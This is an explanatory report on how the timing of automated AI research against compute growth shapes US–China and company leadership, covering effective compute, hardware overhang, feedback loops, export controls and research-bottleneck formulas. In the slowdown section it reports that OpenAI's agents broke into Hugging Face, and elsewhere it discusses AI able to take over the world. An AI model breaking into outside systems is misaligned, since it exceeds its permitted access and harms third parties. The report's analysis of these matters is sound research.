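# How the timing of compute accumulation shapes which actors lead in transformative AI

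## What the claim says and what it assumes

Forecasts of who will lead in advanced AI often rest on the argument that the outcome depends on whether AI takes over most AI research before or after rivals have built up their computing power. AI systems already write much of the code that goes into their successors. If they soon do most of the research as well, whoever owns the most computer chips at that moment can put the most AI systems to work on it, and rivals may find the gap hard to close. If this happens fifteen years from now, today's chips will be obsolete, and the advantage may go to whoever has built the most in the meantime.

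A hypothetical example shows how much the date can matter. Suppose country A has five times the AI computing power of country B, and B builds fast enough to cut that ratio by a third every year. The ratio falls to about 3.3 after one year, 2.2 after two, 1.5 after three and 1 after four. If AI begins to speed up AI research after one year, A has more than three times B's computing power at that point. If this happens after five years, B is ahead, even though each country's talent, laws and ambition are the same in both cases.

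In most versions of the argument, A is the United States and B is China. Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), while China builds power plants and factories faster. The same reasoning applies to companies. In either case, A and B are competing for the lead in transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the economy and the balance of power about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

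### The basic terms

Compute is the computing power available for training, running and experimenting with AI systems, and specialised chips supply most of it. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 25,000 graphics chips, and says the number could reach the millions by 2030. An actor's compute share is the fraction of the world's AI compute that it controls at a given date.

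Training produces a model, and inference is the use of the finished model. Training is like a medical student's years of study, and inference is like the consultations that follow. But a company can copy a trained model, unlike a doctor, and run as many copies at once as it has chips for, so chips still matter after training ends. Laboratories also use compute for experiments, to test whether an idea works before they commit a full training run to it. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats this research compute as separate from inference compute and from cognitive labour, the thinking that human or machine researchers do.

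Algorithmic efficiency describes how little training compute it takes to reach a given level of capability. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2025), gives a hypothetical example. If it costs $10 million to train a model that solves 40% of a set of coding tasks, an innovation that doubles efficiency reduces the cost of the same score to $5 million. He guessed that such gains, including those from better hardware, came to about a factor of four a year. He also observed that companies spend the savings on training smarter models, which is why better methods have not reduced the demand for chips.

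Multiply physical compute by algorithmic efficiency and the result is effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

In the car analogy, this is the range. A car with 20 litres of fuel that gets 20 kilometres per litre goes as far as one with 40 litres that gets 10. A follower with half the leader's chips can therefore keep up if its methods are twice as efficient. If both use the same methods, the comparison depends only on the ratio of their chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the term more narrowly, for the research work that chips do when they run automated researchers. It also separates efficiency, here the output on a task per unit of compute, from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Doubling efficiency in this sense doubles the output on tasks AI can do but adds nothing on the others.

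Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. AI could in principle speed up progress in software, chip design or chip production. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on software because an improved AI system can go back to work on research almost at once, whereas better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as an acceleration that squeezes years of AI progress into months or less. Chan, Winter and colleagues judged in September 2026 that automation had not yet raised research productivity enough to set one off, though newer systems were probably getting close.

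The largest possible lead is called a decisive strategic advantage, which lets one actor dominate all others if it chooses. Such a lead is very hard for a state to gain over other states. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which examines the case for racing to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), points out that the leader's AI would have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation.

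### Who makes the claim, and how strongly

Amodei published his essay in January 2025, days after the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released a model that came close to American ones in some respects at lower cost. Many people took this as proof that American export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips to China, had failed. Amodei drew the opposite conclusion. He expected that AI better than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars to build, and would most likely arrive in 2026–2027. Several American companies would have the chips by then. Whether China would too depended on the controls, because smugglers can hide tens of thousands of chips but would struggle to hide a million.

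Amodei then described two worlds. If China gets the chips, the United States and China both have powerful AI, and China might still pull ahead by directing more talent and capital to military uses. If it does not, only the United States and its allies have such systems, at least for a while. Recursive self-improvement could prolong that lead. Because AI systems can help to make smarter AI systems, Amodei wrote, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage", a passage that 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* reprinted at length. He called this a possibility and said it was unclear whether the one-sided world would last. A forum post on the essay, *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, objected that China and several others could steal the first such models almost immediately, but conceded that they would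 probably lack the inference compute to compete.

Anthropic itself has since made the point with less hedging. Its May policy paper, *2028* (2026), holds that "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage" and then into a durable lead. More compute lets a laboratory run more experiments, which turn up more algorithmic improvements. This feedback loop strengthens as models take over more of the research.

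The paper describes two scenarios for 2028, by which time the company expects transformative AI to exist. In the first, Washington has stopped chip smuggling and Chinese use of data centres abroad, and has curbed distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and their lead is growing, so China doesn't match the major releases of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the second, Washington has failed to act or has loosened the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China's faster adoption of AI across its economy and armed forces still shifts the balance in its favour.

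Anthropic thinks it highly likely that people will look back on 2026 as the year when American AI could have pulled well ahead, and warns that the opportunity may not last. The company competes with the Chinese laboratories it writes about, so its paper should be read as advocacy as well as forecast. Anthropic qualifies its claim by saying that the competition has no finish line and that a country with slightly weaker models could come out ahead by deploying them faster.

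The clearest statement of the timing argument is *Why America Wins*, a post by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. In the group's scenario, China trails by three to six months through 2028 and never quite closes the gap because it has less compute. The group estimates that the United States has about five times China's compute, and calculates that the leading American project would keep a modest edge even if China pooled most of its chips in a single national effort. It expects the critical period of the intelligence explosion to fall in 2027–2028, while Chinese chipmakers are still catching up.

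The AI Futures Project concedes that China will be in a strong position if the explosion does not happen until the 2030s. It says the same of energy, where China's advantage matters more the longer the race runs. If export controls remain as loosely enforced as they are now, China might make significant quantities of its own chips in the early 2030s. Strict enforcement that also covered chipmaking equipment could delay this to the late 2030s. In this argument, the winner depends on whether rapid AI-driven progress starts before China has a chip industry at scale. Both dates are uncertain, and governments have some influence over them.

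*The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), made the broad argument before any of these texts, claiming that a lead of months could be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion. But Aschenbrenner was much less sure that America's lead in compute was safe. He thought electricity and construction would limit the largest training clusters, and that China might outbuild the United States there. He also expected China to steal the algorithms. His version shows that an early explosion favours the United States only if the shortage is of chips rather than power stations.

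Others have turned this condition into advice. Contrary Research's *Drawing Geopolitical Boundaries*, from an investment firm's research arm, argues that American laboratories could exploit their compute advantage if transformative AI comes within five years, but that if it takes a decade or more, export controls risk speeding up China's own chip industry while weakening American chipmakers. A forum post, *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*, argues that production policy would matter little in either case. If transformative AI comes soon, the policy would come too late, and if it comes much later, the winner will be whoever benefits more from AI. After readers objected, the author accepted that export controls, unlike production policy, probably would matter.

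The claim has also been made about companies. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) cites a TechCrunch report on a pitch deck in which Anthropic told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025/26 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch in later cycles. Those cycles are only now beginning, so it is early to judge the prediction. But in May 2026 Anthropic estimated the American lead over Chinese laboratories at several months or more, a gap that could still be closed.

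### Who rejects the framing

Critics attack different parts of it, and several accept more of the mechanism than one might expect.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, object that a race could end in defeat, war or the loss of human control over AI, and that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Two of the three had already argued, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), that racing is a mistake even if we accept its supporters' main assumptions. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that the same assumptions that motivate a race to superintelligence also imply that the race would be extremely dangerous. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) expresses doubt that anyone could use superintelligent systems to gain a decisive advantage, since the systems would probably have their own goals.

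Other writers object to describing AI competition as a race. Contributors to Lawfare write that it has no finish line and that AI knowledge leaks and gets copied. Paul Triolo, in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, criticises the zero-sum belief that whoever reaches human-level AI first wins. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the race narrative to technology companies that used it in advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* reads Chinese strategy as a bet on applications and robots by people who do not really believe in recursive self-improvement. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the spread of a technology through an economy matters more than its invention. 404 Media rejects the choice between American and Chinese dominance and asks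 why neither country could decline to turn the technology into a weapon.

Someone can believe that an early intelligence explosion would give the United States a lasting lead and still think it reckless to pursue one, so an objection to racing does not dispute the forecast. The more direct challenge comes from critics who say that knowledge leaks or that adoption counts for more than invention. If they are right, the order of events matters much less.

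### The six assumptions

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, identifies three assumptions behind the strong version of the race story, including that AI can accelerate AI research and that, past a certain point, the leader can hold or widen its lead indefinitely. The argument about timing also depends on where the chips are and who can use them, so it rests on six assumptions. The strong form of the claim, that an early lead decides the outcome permanently, requires all six. If each had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent (they are not), the chance that all six were true would be about one in four. A weaker claim, that the early leader stays ahead for some years, can still be true if one or two of the assumptions hold only in part.

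1. AI research can accelerate on existing chips. Better software alone has to be enough to speed up progress, without a wait for new factories and data centres.
2. Compute shares are unequal and slow to change. An actor that is far behind when the acceleration starts must be unable to build its way level before the outcome is settled.
3. One project can command a large share. A country's total counts for little if dozens of companies divide it among competing models and unrelated services.
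4. A lead compounds. Better AI has to produce research gains that widen the gap, faster than diminishing returns allow the follower to close it.
5. Rivals cannot copy quickly, whether through publications, hiring, theft, openly released models or distillation.
6. Capability turns quickly into power. The leader must convert better AI into economic or military strength before the follower reaches the same level.

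## Why the order of software and hardware progress matters

### Two curves and a date

In a simple model of why order matters, the actor that leads when the acceleration begins is the one with the largest share of compute on the date AI systems take over most AI research. Compute shares can change over the years, so which actor leads depends on when that date falls.

Shares need one correction first, because nobody can put every chip it owns to work on research:

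usable compute = world compute × share × fraction available for AI research

World compute is the same for everyone, so it doesn't affect a comparison between two actors. The date of automation, T, determines which of them leads only if their compute curves cross during the period in which T might fall. Otherwise, T affects only the size of the leader's head start. A forecast that early automation favours the United States and late automation favours China therefore depends on both T and the date the curves cross, and an error in either can reverse it.

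How soon B catches up with A depends on how far behind B starts and how much faster its compute grows. If A starts with R times B's compute, and B's yearly growth factor is g times A's, B catches up after log R / log g years. In the earlier example of countries A and B, R was 5 and g was 1.5, which gives about four years.

Estimates of the American lead over China vary, partly because they count different things. The AI Futures Project puts it at about five to one. Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) gives nine to one. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites about sixteen to one for the top laboratories. The table shows the g that each ratio requires, where g is B's yearly growth factor divided by A's.

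| Starting ratio | To cross in 2 years | To cross in 5 years | To cross in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 1 | 2.24 | 1.38 | 1.17 |
| 9 to 1 | 3.00 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| 16 to 1 | 4.00 | 1.74 | 1.32 |

Suppose A starts with nine times B's compute, and A's stock grows 2.5-fold a year. To catch up in ten years, B's stock has to grow about 3.1-fold a year. Catching up in five years takes 3.9-fold annual growth, and in two years, 7.5-fold. B can therefore close the gap over a decade by building modestly faster than A, but closing it in two years would take something like a sudden, very large increase in its supply of chips.

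In the model, T is a date set by outside factors. This is a simplification, because more compute for experiments also brings T forward. A commenter on a post by the AI safety researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Alex Mallen made the related objection that people who ask how much progress comes from algorithms overlook how much compute it takes to find those algorithms. The actor with the most chips therefore has some influence over when the comparison takes place.

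### What a growing stock of chips changes

An actor's share of the world's AI compute does not show how fast the total is growing. In January 2026 the research institute Epoch AI reported in its *Data Insights* that global AI computing capacity was doubling every seven months. At that rate, the total would grow about 35-fold in three years, and an actor that held a constant 1% share would end up with compute equal to about 35% of today's total.

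That trend has probably not lasted. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 (doubling every nine months), down from roughly sixfold growth in 2023. These figures cover new chips rather than the whole stock, but the stock can't grow faster than the additions for long. At 2.5-fold a year, a three-year delay brings about 16 times as much compute rather than 35, and the actor with 1% needs almost four years to reach the same point. There were signs of a further slowdown, but they were not statistically significant and might only have reflected a lull between chip generations.

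Even a sixteenfold increase could allow many new competitors to enter. Suppose an automated research staff as good as a leading laboratory's needs a third of today's world compute. Hardly anyone could run one now, but in about four years an actor with 1% of the world's chips could. This example assumes that the actor keeps up its purchases and that the compute requirement stays the same, though better algorithms would lower it and larger models would raise it. Being able to compete would not necessarily put the actor in the lead, since a rival with 30% of the world's chips would still have thirty times as many.

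A later start could also be more abrupt, because the same AI system could run in more copies on its first day. Chips have recently become both more numerous and better at running AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps). By Epoch AI's count in November 2026, the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. If agent capacity kept growing at that rate, an AI researcher that arrived two years late could start with about 21 times as many copies.

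### Early and slow, or late and sudden

The idea that a late start would be sharper dates from October 2010, when Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg presented it at a conference on computing and philosophy in Munich. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010) began with a forecast by several well-known researchers. They expected computers to match the processing power of the human brain within a few decades and the software for human-level AI to follow within another two decades, so human-level AI would arrive before 2060.

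The step from hardware to software is weak, because people can have a fast computer without knowing how to write an intelligent program. In *Why early singularities are softer*, a summary of his talk, Sandberg (2010) pointed out that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical improvement in AI. Perhaps progress in AI depended on rare ideas that come one after another, in which case ten times as many researchers would not find them ten times as fast.

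Shulman and Sandberg then asked how much computing power would be available when human-level AI arrived. If the software is easy to develop, the first such system appears when even a rich project can barely afford to run it. Little hardware is left for more copies, so the intelligence explosion can at first grow only as fast as the supply of chips. If the software is hard to develop, chips keep getting cheaper while researchers search for the missing idea. By the time they find it, computers are far more powerful than the program needs, and thousands of copies can run immediately.

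They concluded that optimists about software should expect an early and fairly gradual intelligence explosion, while pessimists should expect a late and sudden one. They found it hard to argue for a late but smooth explosion. Sandberg thought a sudden explosion would be more dangerous because societies would be unprepared and the first mover would gain so much that it would be tempted to cut corners on safety.

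The surplus of chips in the late case is called a hardware overhang. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines it as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time someone develops the software. Without an overhang, the first powerful AI would be expensive to run and so would remain rare for a while.

With an overhang, more actors own enough chips to take part, but being slightly ahead is a bigger advantage. Shulman and Armstrong, comparing AI with the nuclear arms race, argued that a rival only months behind could be many technological generations behind until it had its own intelligence explosion. An overhang therefore makes the winner harder to predict, but doesn't necessarily make the result more equal.

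The two cases have also become harder to distinguish since 2010. Shulman and Sandberg imagined hardware improving on its own schedule while AI researchers struggled. Today, AI's success leads companies to buy more chips, which in turn help improve AI. Leading laboratories train with about as much hardware as they can afford, which resembles the early case. But training a model takes far more hardware than running one copy of it. If a company trains a system on 200,000 chips and each copy needs 20, it can run 10,000 copies on the same chips the day training ends.

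Factories may also have room to make more AI chips. When Greenblatt and Mallen wrote, AI chips made up around 15% of the most advanced production at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's leading chips. A developer with enough money could have bought several times as many AI chips by outbidding phone makers, without waiting for a new factory. An early start might therefore be less gradual than the 2010 argument implies.

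Some people concluded from the overhang argument that AI developers should hurry. They reasoned that if the most capable systems always used much of the world's computing power, no breakthrough could suddenly make it possible to run thousands of them, and society would have time to adapt. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used this argument in 2023.

The companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* responds to the argument for racing ahead in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*. Even a system that needed a significant fraction of the world's compute might be smart enough to discover much more efficient algorithms, after which the same chips could run a thousand better systems. There appears to be plenty of room for such efficiency gains, since a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a human uses about as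 much as a large light bulb. The page also argues that meeting smarter AI sooner probably wouldn't teach anyone how to make it safe, and notes that Altman went on to build far more computing hardware, which makes an overhang larger.

The point about efficiency amends the 2010 argument more than it refutes it, because Sandberg claimed only that an early explosion would begin at the pace of hardware growth. If better software can then keep speeding up progress on the same chips, an explosion that starts gradually could accelerate rapidly within months.

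### Which loop drives the acceleration

Compute share at T is the right comparison only if software drives the acceleration. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes three feedback loops through which AI could improve AI.

In the software loop, AI does the work of an AI lab's researchers and engineers, such as improving training algorithms and data. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of semiconductor companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print circuits onto chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run the factories and mine the raw materials.

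The feedback loops in software and hardware progress run at very different speeds. Training a new leading model takes about three months. A better chip technology takes many months to have an effect, because manufacturers have to adapt their factories to it and then produce a new stock of chips. Building new factories takes years.

Forethought expects AI to take over software research first, then chip research, then chip production. Software research is entirely virtual, and AI companies can generate the training data for it themselves. Chip research relies on physical experiments and on specialised knowledge that experts outside the AI companies pass on to apprentices. Chip production needs advanced robotics, which has progressed slowly.

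A feedback loop accelerates if doubling the effort more than doubles the output, because each doubling then takes less time than the one before. For software, Forethought's central estimate is 1.2 doublings of output for each doubling of research effort, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, so the odds of acceleration are about even. Chip technology has a better record, with about five doublings of computing power per dollar for each doubling of research inputs. But those inputs included equipment as well as thinking, and further gains will get harder near the physical limits. Chip production looks the most promising, because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, and any improvement in their design raises the return further.

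| Type of explosion | Loops involved | Odds that the newest loop accelerates alone | Odds that all its loops together accelerate | Where Forethought expects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Software | 50% | 50% | United States |
| AI-technology | Software and chip technology | 65% | 75% | United States, with Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands |
| Full-stack | All three | 80% | 90% | More countries, including China and the Gulf states |

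Forethought calls these numbers very rough, and they leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles.

Whoever already has the most chips and the best algorithms would lead a software explosion, which could concentrate power in one country or even one company. Once progress also depends on better chips, companies and countries in the semiconductor supply chain gain influence because they can withhold something AI companies need. A full-stack explosion would also depend on mining, construction and energy, and Forethought thinks countries with a strong industrial base and permissive regulation would have better prospects in that case.

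The two-curve model therefore needs to plot chips for a software explosion and how fast each country can expand its industry for a full-stack explosion. In a full-stack explosion, today's stock of chips is only a head start.

The lead might also be contested more than once. In a scenario that Forethought finds fairly plausible, software improvements raise effective compute about a thousandfold and then run out, after which further progress depends on the slower hardware feedback loops. The United States could be ahead at that point and still have to defend its lead through years of factory building. In another scenario, software improves at least a millionfold and helps shorten construction times, so the industrial phase starts before a follower has had much time to build.

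Greenblatt and Mallen ask whether developers could build AI capable of taking over the world without first using AI to raise chip production more than tenfold above its trend. They put the chance that this is feasible at about 75%, and the chance that it happens this way at about 60%, provided that AI surpasses top human experts before 2040. If chip production did rise that much first, the build-up would show everyone how powerful AI had become, constructing new factories would slow progress, and ASML and the Netherlands might gain influence over what happened next.

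A commenter thought these odds were too high, because algorithms and hardware had always advanced together and there was no obvious reason for algorithms to pull far ahead. The two researchers expected to revise their numbers after more thought. Still, their estimates and Forethought's both leave a large chance that chip factories will matter before the outcome is settled, in which case an early lead in compute is worth less.

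### What a deliberate slowdown does to the order

A slowdown delays T while the world keeps making chips. In 2026, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as Axios reported in August. It paused training again in September, according to the Associated Press, and then cancelled the release of a new model. Parrack estimates that failed training runs, forced pauses and the cancelled release set the company back by weeks to months.

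Delays this short hardly affect the order. If world compute grows 2.5-fold a year, it grows by less than 4% in two weeks.

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used the time to make AI safer. He wanted companies to improve their models more slowly, without stopping training. But if the world's compute kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would increase about sixfold in two years. By Shulman and Sandberg's reasoning, automated research would then begin more abruptly than without the delay.

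Amodei still wants to limit a rival's compute by keeping advanced chips out of China, as he proposed in 2025. He called for a crackdown on smuggling and wanted democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. He also supported limits on chipmaking equipment, as The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Kumari (2026) notes in *AI slow down* that he accepted that the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down.

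How much room that leaves depends on how one measures the lead. *China's AI runs on American chips*, published by 80,000 Hours, quotes former White House AI adviser David Sacks as saying that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that every month counted. By this measure, a slowdown of a year or two would erase the lead.

Parrack replies that the real advantage is in compute, where the United States is years ahead. He estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which might allow research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. An American laboratory could therefore match China's pace with a fraction of its chips and use the rest for safety, security and serving customers.

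The arithmetic partly supports Parrack. If America has nine times as much compute as China, a two-year delay lets China overtake it only if China's yearly growth factor is more than three times America's. China's domestic chip factories are unlikely to grow that fast so soon, but large purchases of foreign chips would bring it closer to that rate. Export controls therefore matter more during a slowdown than before it. Parrack lists their failure among the main objections to his argument, along with the possibility that China pools its chips while American companies cannot. According to NDTV, Trump has been open to selling China Nvidia's H200 chips, though Beijing has so far avoided them to develop its own industry.

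An American slowdown might also delay China. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project argues that Chinese companies would then have weaker American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. In the model's terms, each country has its own T, and China's T depends partly on America's.

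That protection has limits. ChinaTalk relies on a calculation by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that sixteen times the compute should by itself give a lead of about 13 months. If each doubling contributes equally, an American laboratory that halved its research compute would lose a little over three months, and one that cut it tenfold would lose almost 11. ChinaTalk concludes that restrictions on compute would take away a chunk of the lead but probably not all of it. This seems reasonable for moderate cuts but doubtful for severe ones.

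One of the AI Futures Project's proposals would require companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for safety research whose results they publish, which leaves 5% for making models more capable. The chips would stay in place, which would preserve the lead in hardware and let the government relax the rules if China sped up. But the policy would also create a compute overhang, because a company that moved all its compute back to capability research would immediately have twenty times as much for it.

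China may not join a slowdown. Trump rejected one, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development, as Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still wanted to work with China on safety while keeping the export controls. A speed limit would postpone T and also weaken the acceleration that makes T important. If both the United States and China observed one, no single date would settle who leads, and a follower that builds faster would have longer to catch up. If only the United States did, it would have to rely on its lead in chips for as long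 as the limit lasted.

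## Whether AI research can accelerate on a fixed stock of chips

New chip factories take years to build, so a sudden acceleration in AI research would have to happen mostly on chips that already exist. Automated researchers could think faster than people and work in far greater numbers, but they would still need chips to test their ideas.

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario, describes a typical month at an AI laboratory. Most of the chips are busy training the next large model. Teams share the rest, and each team does about one small training run a week, with even smaller ones in between to find bugs. Ideas that do well move on to larger tests, and those that also do well there become part of the next large model.

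Kokotajlo and Lifland then imagine an AI system that makes the coding in this process about 100 times as fast. They estimate that research as a whole would go only about five times as fast, because people would still have to wait for results, discuss them and decide what to try next. If coding took up 80% of a project's time, for example, even instant coding would make the project only five times as fast.

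If AI chose and interpreted the experiments, research would no longer have to wait for people, but the experiments would still take time and chips. More thinking can replace some experiments. A very large number of automated researchers could design better experiments, stop hopeless ones early and learn more from small ones. People disagree about how much experimentation this can replace.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that AI research can accelerate greatly without more chips. It estimates that the efficiency of both training and running language models doubles about every six months. At that rate, chips that can run 10,000 automated researchers today could run 40,000 in a year, and the additional researchers would improve the software faster still. The paper recognises two main obstacles. A fixed stock of chips limits how many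 experiments can run in parallel, and each new generation of models takes months to train. However, the paper argues that better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so both could speed up as the software improves.

Sceptics reply that ideas get harder to find. Once a laboratory has made its experiments as efficient as it can, each further advance takes more experiments, so progress slows unless the laboratory gets more chips.

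### The formula and its ceilings

Both sides use a formula that economists call a constant-elasticity production function. It has two inputs, the compute available for experiments (C) and the amount of thinking that goes into research (L, for labour). Both equal 1 today, and so does the pace of research:

pace = (½ × C^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ (rho) describes how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is 1, they are interchangeable and the pace is their average. As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes the square root of C × L, so doubling the pace with the same compute takes four times as many researchers. If ρ is negative, the scarcer input limits how much the other can raise the pace.

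A negative ρ also puts a ceiling on the speed of research when compute is fixed. If ρ = -0.5 and compute stays at 1, L^ρ equals 1/√L, which shrinks towards zero as the number of researchers grows. The speed of research then approaches (½)^(-2) = 4, so it can never exceed four times today's speed, however many researchers there are or however brilliant they become. For any negative ρ, the ceiling is 2^(1/|ρ|).

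| ρ | Pace with 100 times the researchers | With 1,000 times | With 100,000 times | With unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 32 | 316 | No limit |
| -0.1 | 7.7 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| -0.2 | 6 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| -0.5 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4 | 4 |

The formula gives thinking and experiments equal weight, but spending suggests that experiments matter more today. If a company divides its budget sensibly, an input's share of spending shows how much it contributes. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, put compute at about two-thirds of research spending at leading laboratories. Giving compute a weight of two-thirds lowers the ceiling at ρ = -0.2 from 32 to 7.6. Even at ρ = 0, a thousand times as many researchers would make research only 10 times as fast, rather than 32.

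### A software lead against a shortage of chips

The same formula shows how much a laboratory can make up for a shortage of chips with better software. Suppose that a small laboratory has c times the compute of a large one, where c is less than 1, and that its software is A times as efficient at running automated researchers. It can run c × A times as many researchers as the large laboratory, but only c times as many experiments. Its research input, relative to the large laboratory's, is then:

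research input = c × (½ + ½A^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The numbers below are illustrations calculated from this formula, not published estimates. If the small laboratory's software is 25 times as efficient, it can match a rival with five times its compute at ρ = 0, about 3.9 times at ρ = -0.2 and about 2.8 times at ρ = -0.5. At ρ = -0.5, even an unlimited software lead could offset at most a fourfold compute disadvantage, so it could not make up for a fivefold one.

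The next table turns the calculation around, using the three estimates of the American lead in compute from the previous section.

| ρ | Software lead needed to offset 5 to 1 in compute | 9 to 1 | 16 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 81 | 256 |
| -0.1 | 34 | 150 | 750 |
| -0.2 | 54 | 500 | 14,000 |
| -0.5 | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

These leads are much larger than today's. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a 25-fold lead is almost three years of progress. At that rate, ChinaTalk's estimate that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind corresponds to a software gap of about 1.8-fold. Even at ρ = 0, a lead of that size would offset a difference in compute of only about a third. Software leads large enough to offset the existing compute gaps would probably have to come from automated research.

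The example leaves out several factors, some of which favour the small laboratory. Its better software would probably also reduce the compute needed for each experiment. If experiments also needed only a twenty-fifth of the compute, the laboratory could offset a 25-fold shortage of compute whatever the value of ρ. Its automated researchers might also be smarter, but the formula includes only their number. The large laboratory, however, could use its extra chips to train larger models. The example also ignores copying and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

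### Attempts to measure the bottleneck

A laboratory could best estimate ρ by giving randomly chosen teams extra compute or extra researchers and comparing their progress. Ho and Whitfill propose experiments with random compute budgets. As a cheaper substitute, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, suggest asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the compute or both. For now, estimates come from company spending, other industries and expert judgement.

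#### What laboratories buy

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, examines spending at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. Laboratories should have responded by buying far more compute per employee if chips can easily replace researchers, but hardly any more if research needs the two in fixed proportions.

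Whitfill and Wu measured this response with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), where ρ = 1 - 1/σ. A σ above 1 means ρ is positive and there is no ceiling. Their first estimate was 2.58. At that value, a laboratory buys about six times as much compute per employee when the price of compute halves relative to wages.

The second estimate counted experiments instead of raw compute. The largest models have grown so fast that an experiment close to their size has become more expensive, even though chips have become cheaper. Measured this way, σ was -0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

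The same 27 observations therefore support either no bottleneck or a complete one, depending on whether the model accounts for the size of the largest training runs. There is some reason to prefer the model that does, because accounting for their size should not have changed the result if the other model were right.

But the second estimate has a serious weakness of its own. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory could run, which is what the second model is about, therefore never varies in their data. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong.

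The first estimate is also less secure than it looks. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, σ fell to 0.89, or a ρ of about -0.12. They describe the result as qualitatively similar, but with equal weights it would mean a ceiling of roughly 330 instead of none. The margin of error includes values of σ above 1, and the data are too thin to settle whether a ceiling exists.

#### What other industries suggest

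Economists' estimates of ρ for workers and machinery in the wider economy range from about -1.2 to -0.15. One study of American manufacturing found about -0.4. If AI research resembled manufacturing, unlimited automated researchers would make it only about six times as fast, and diminishing returns would then slow it down.

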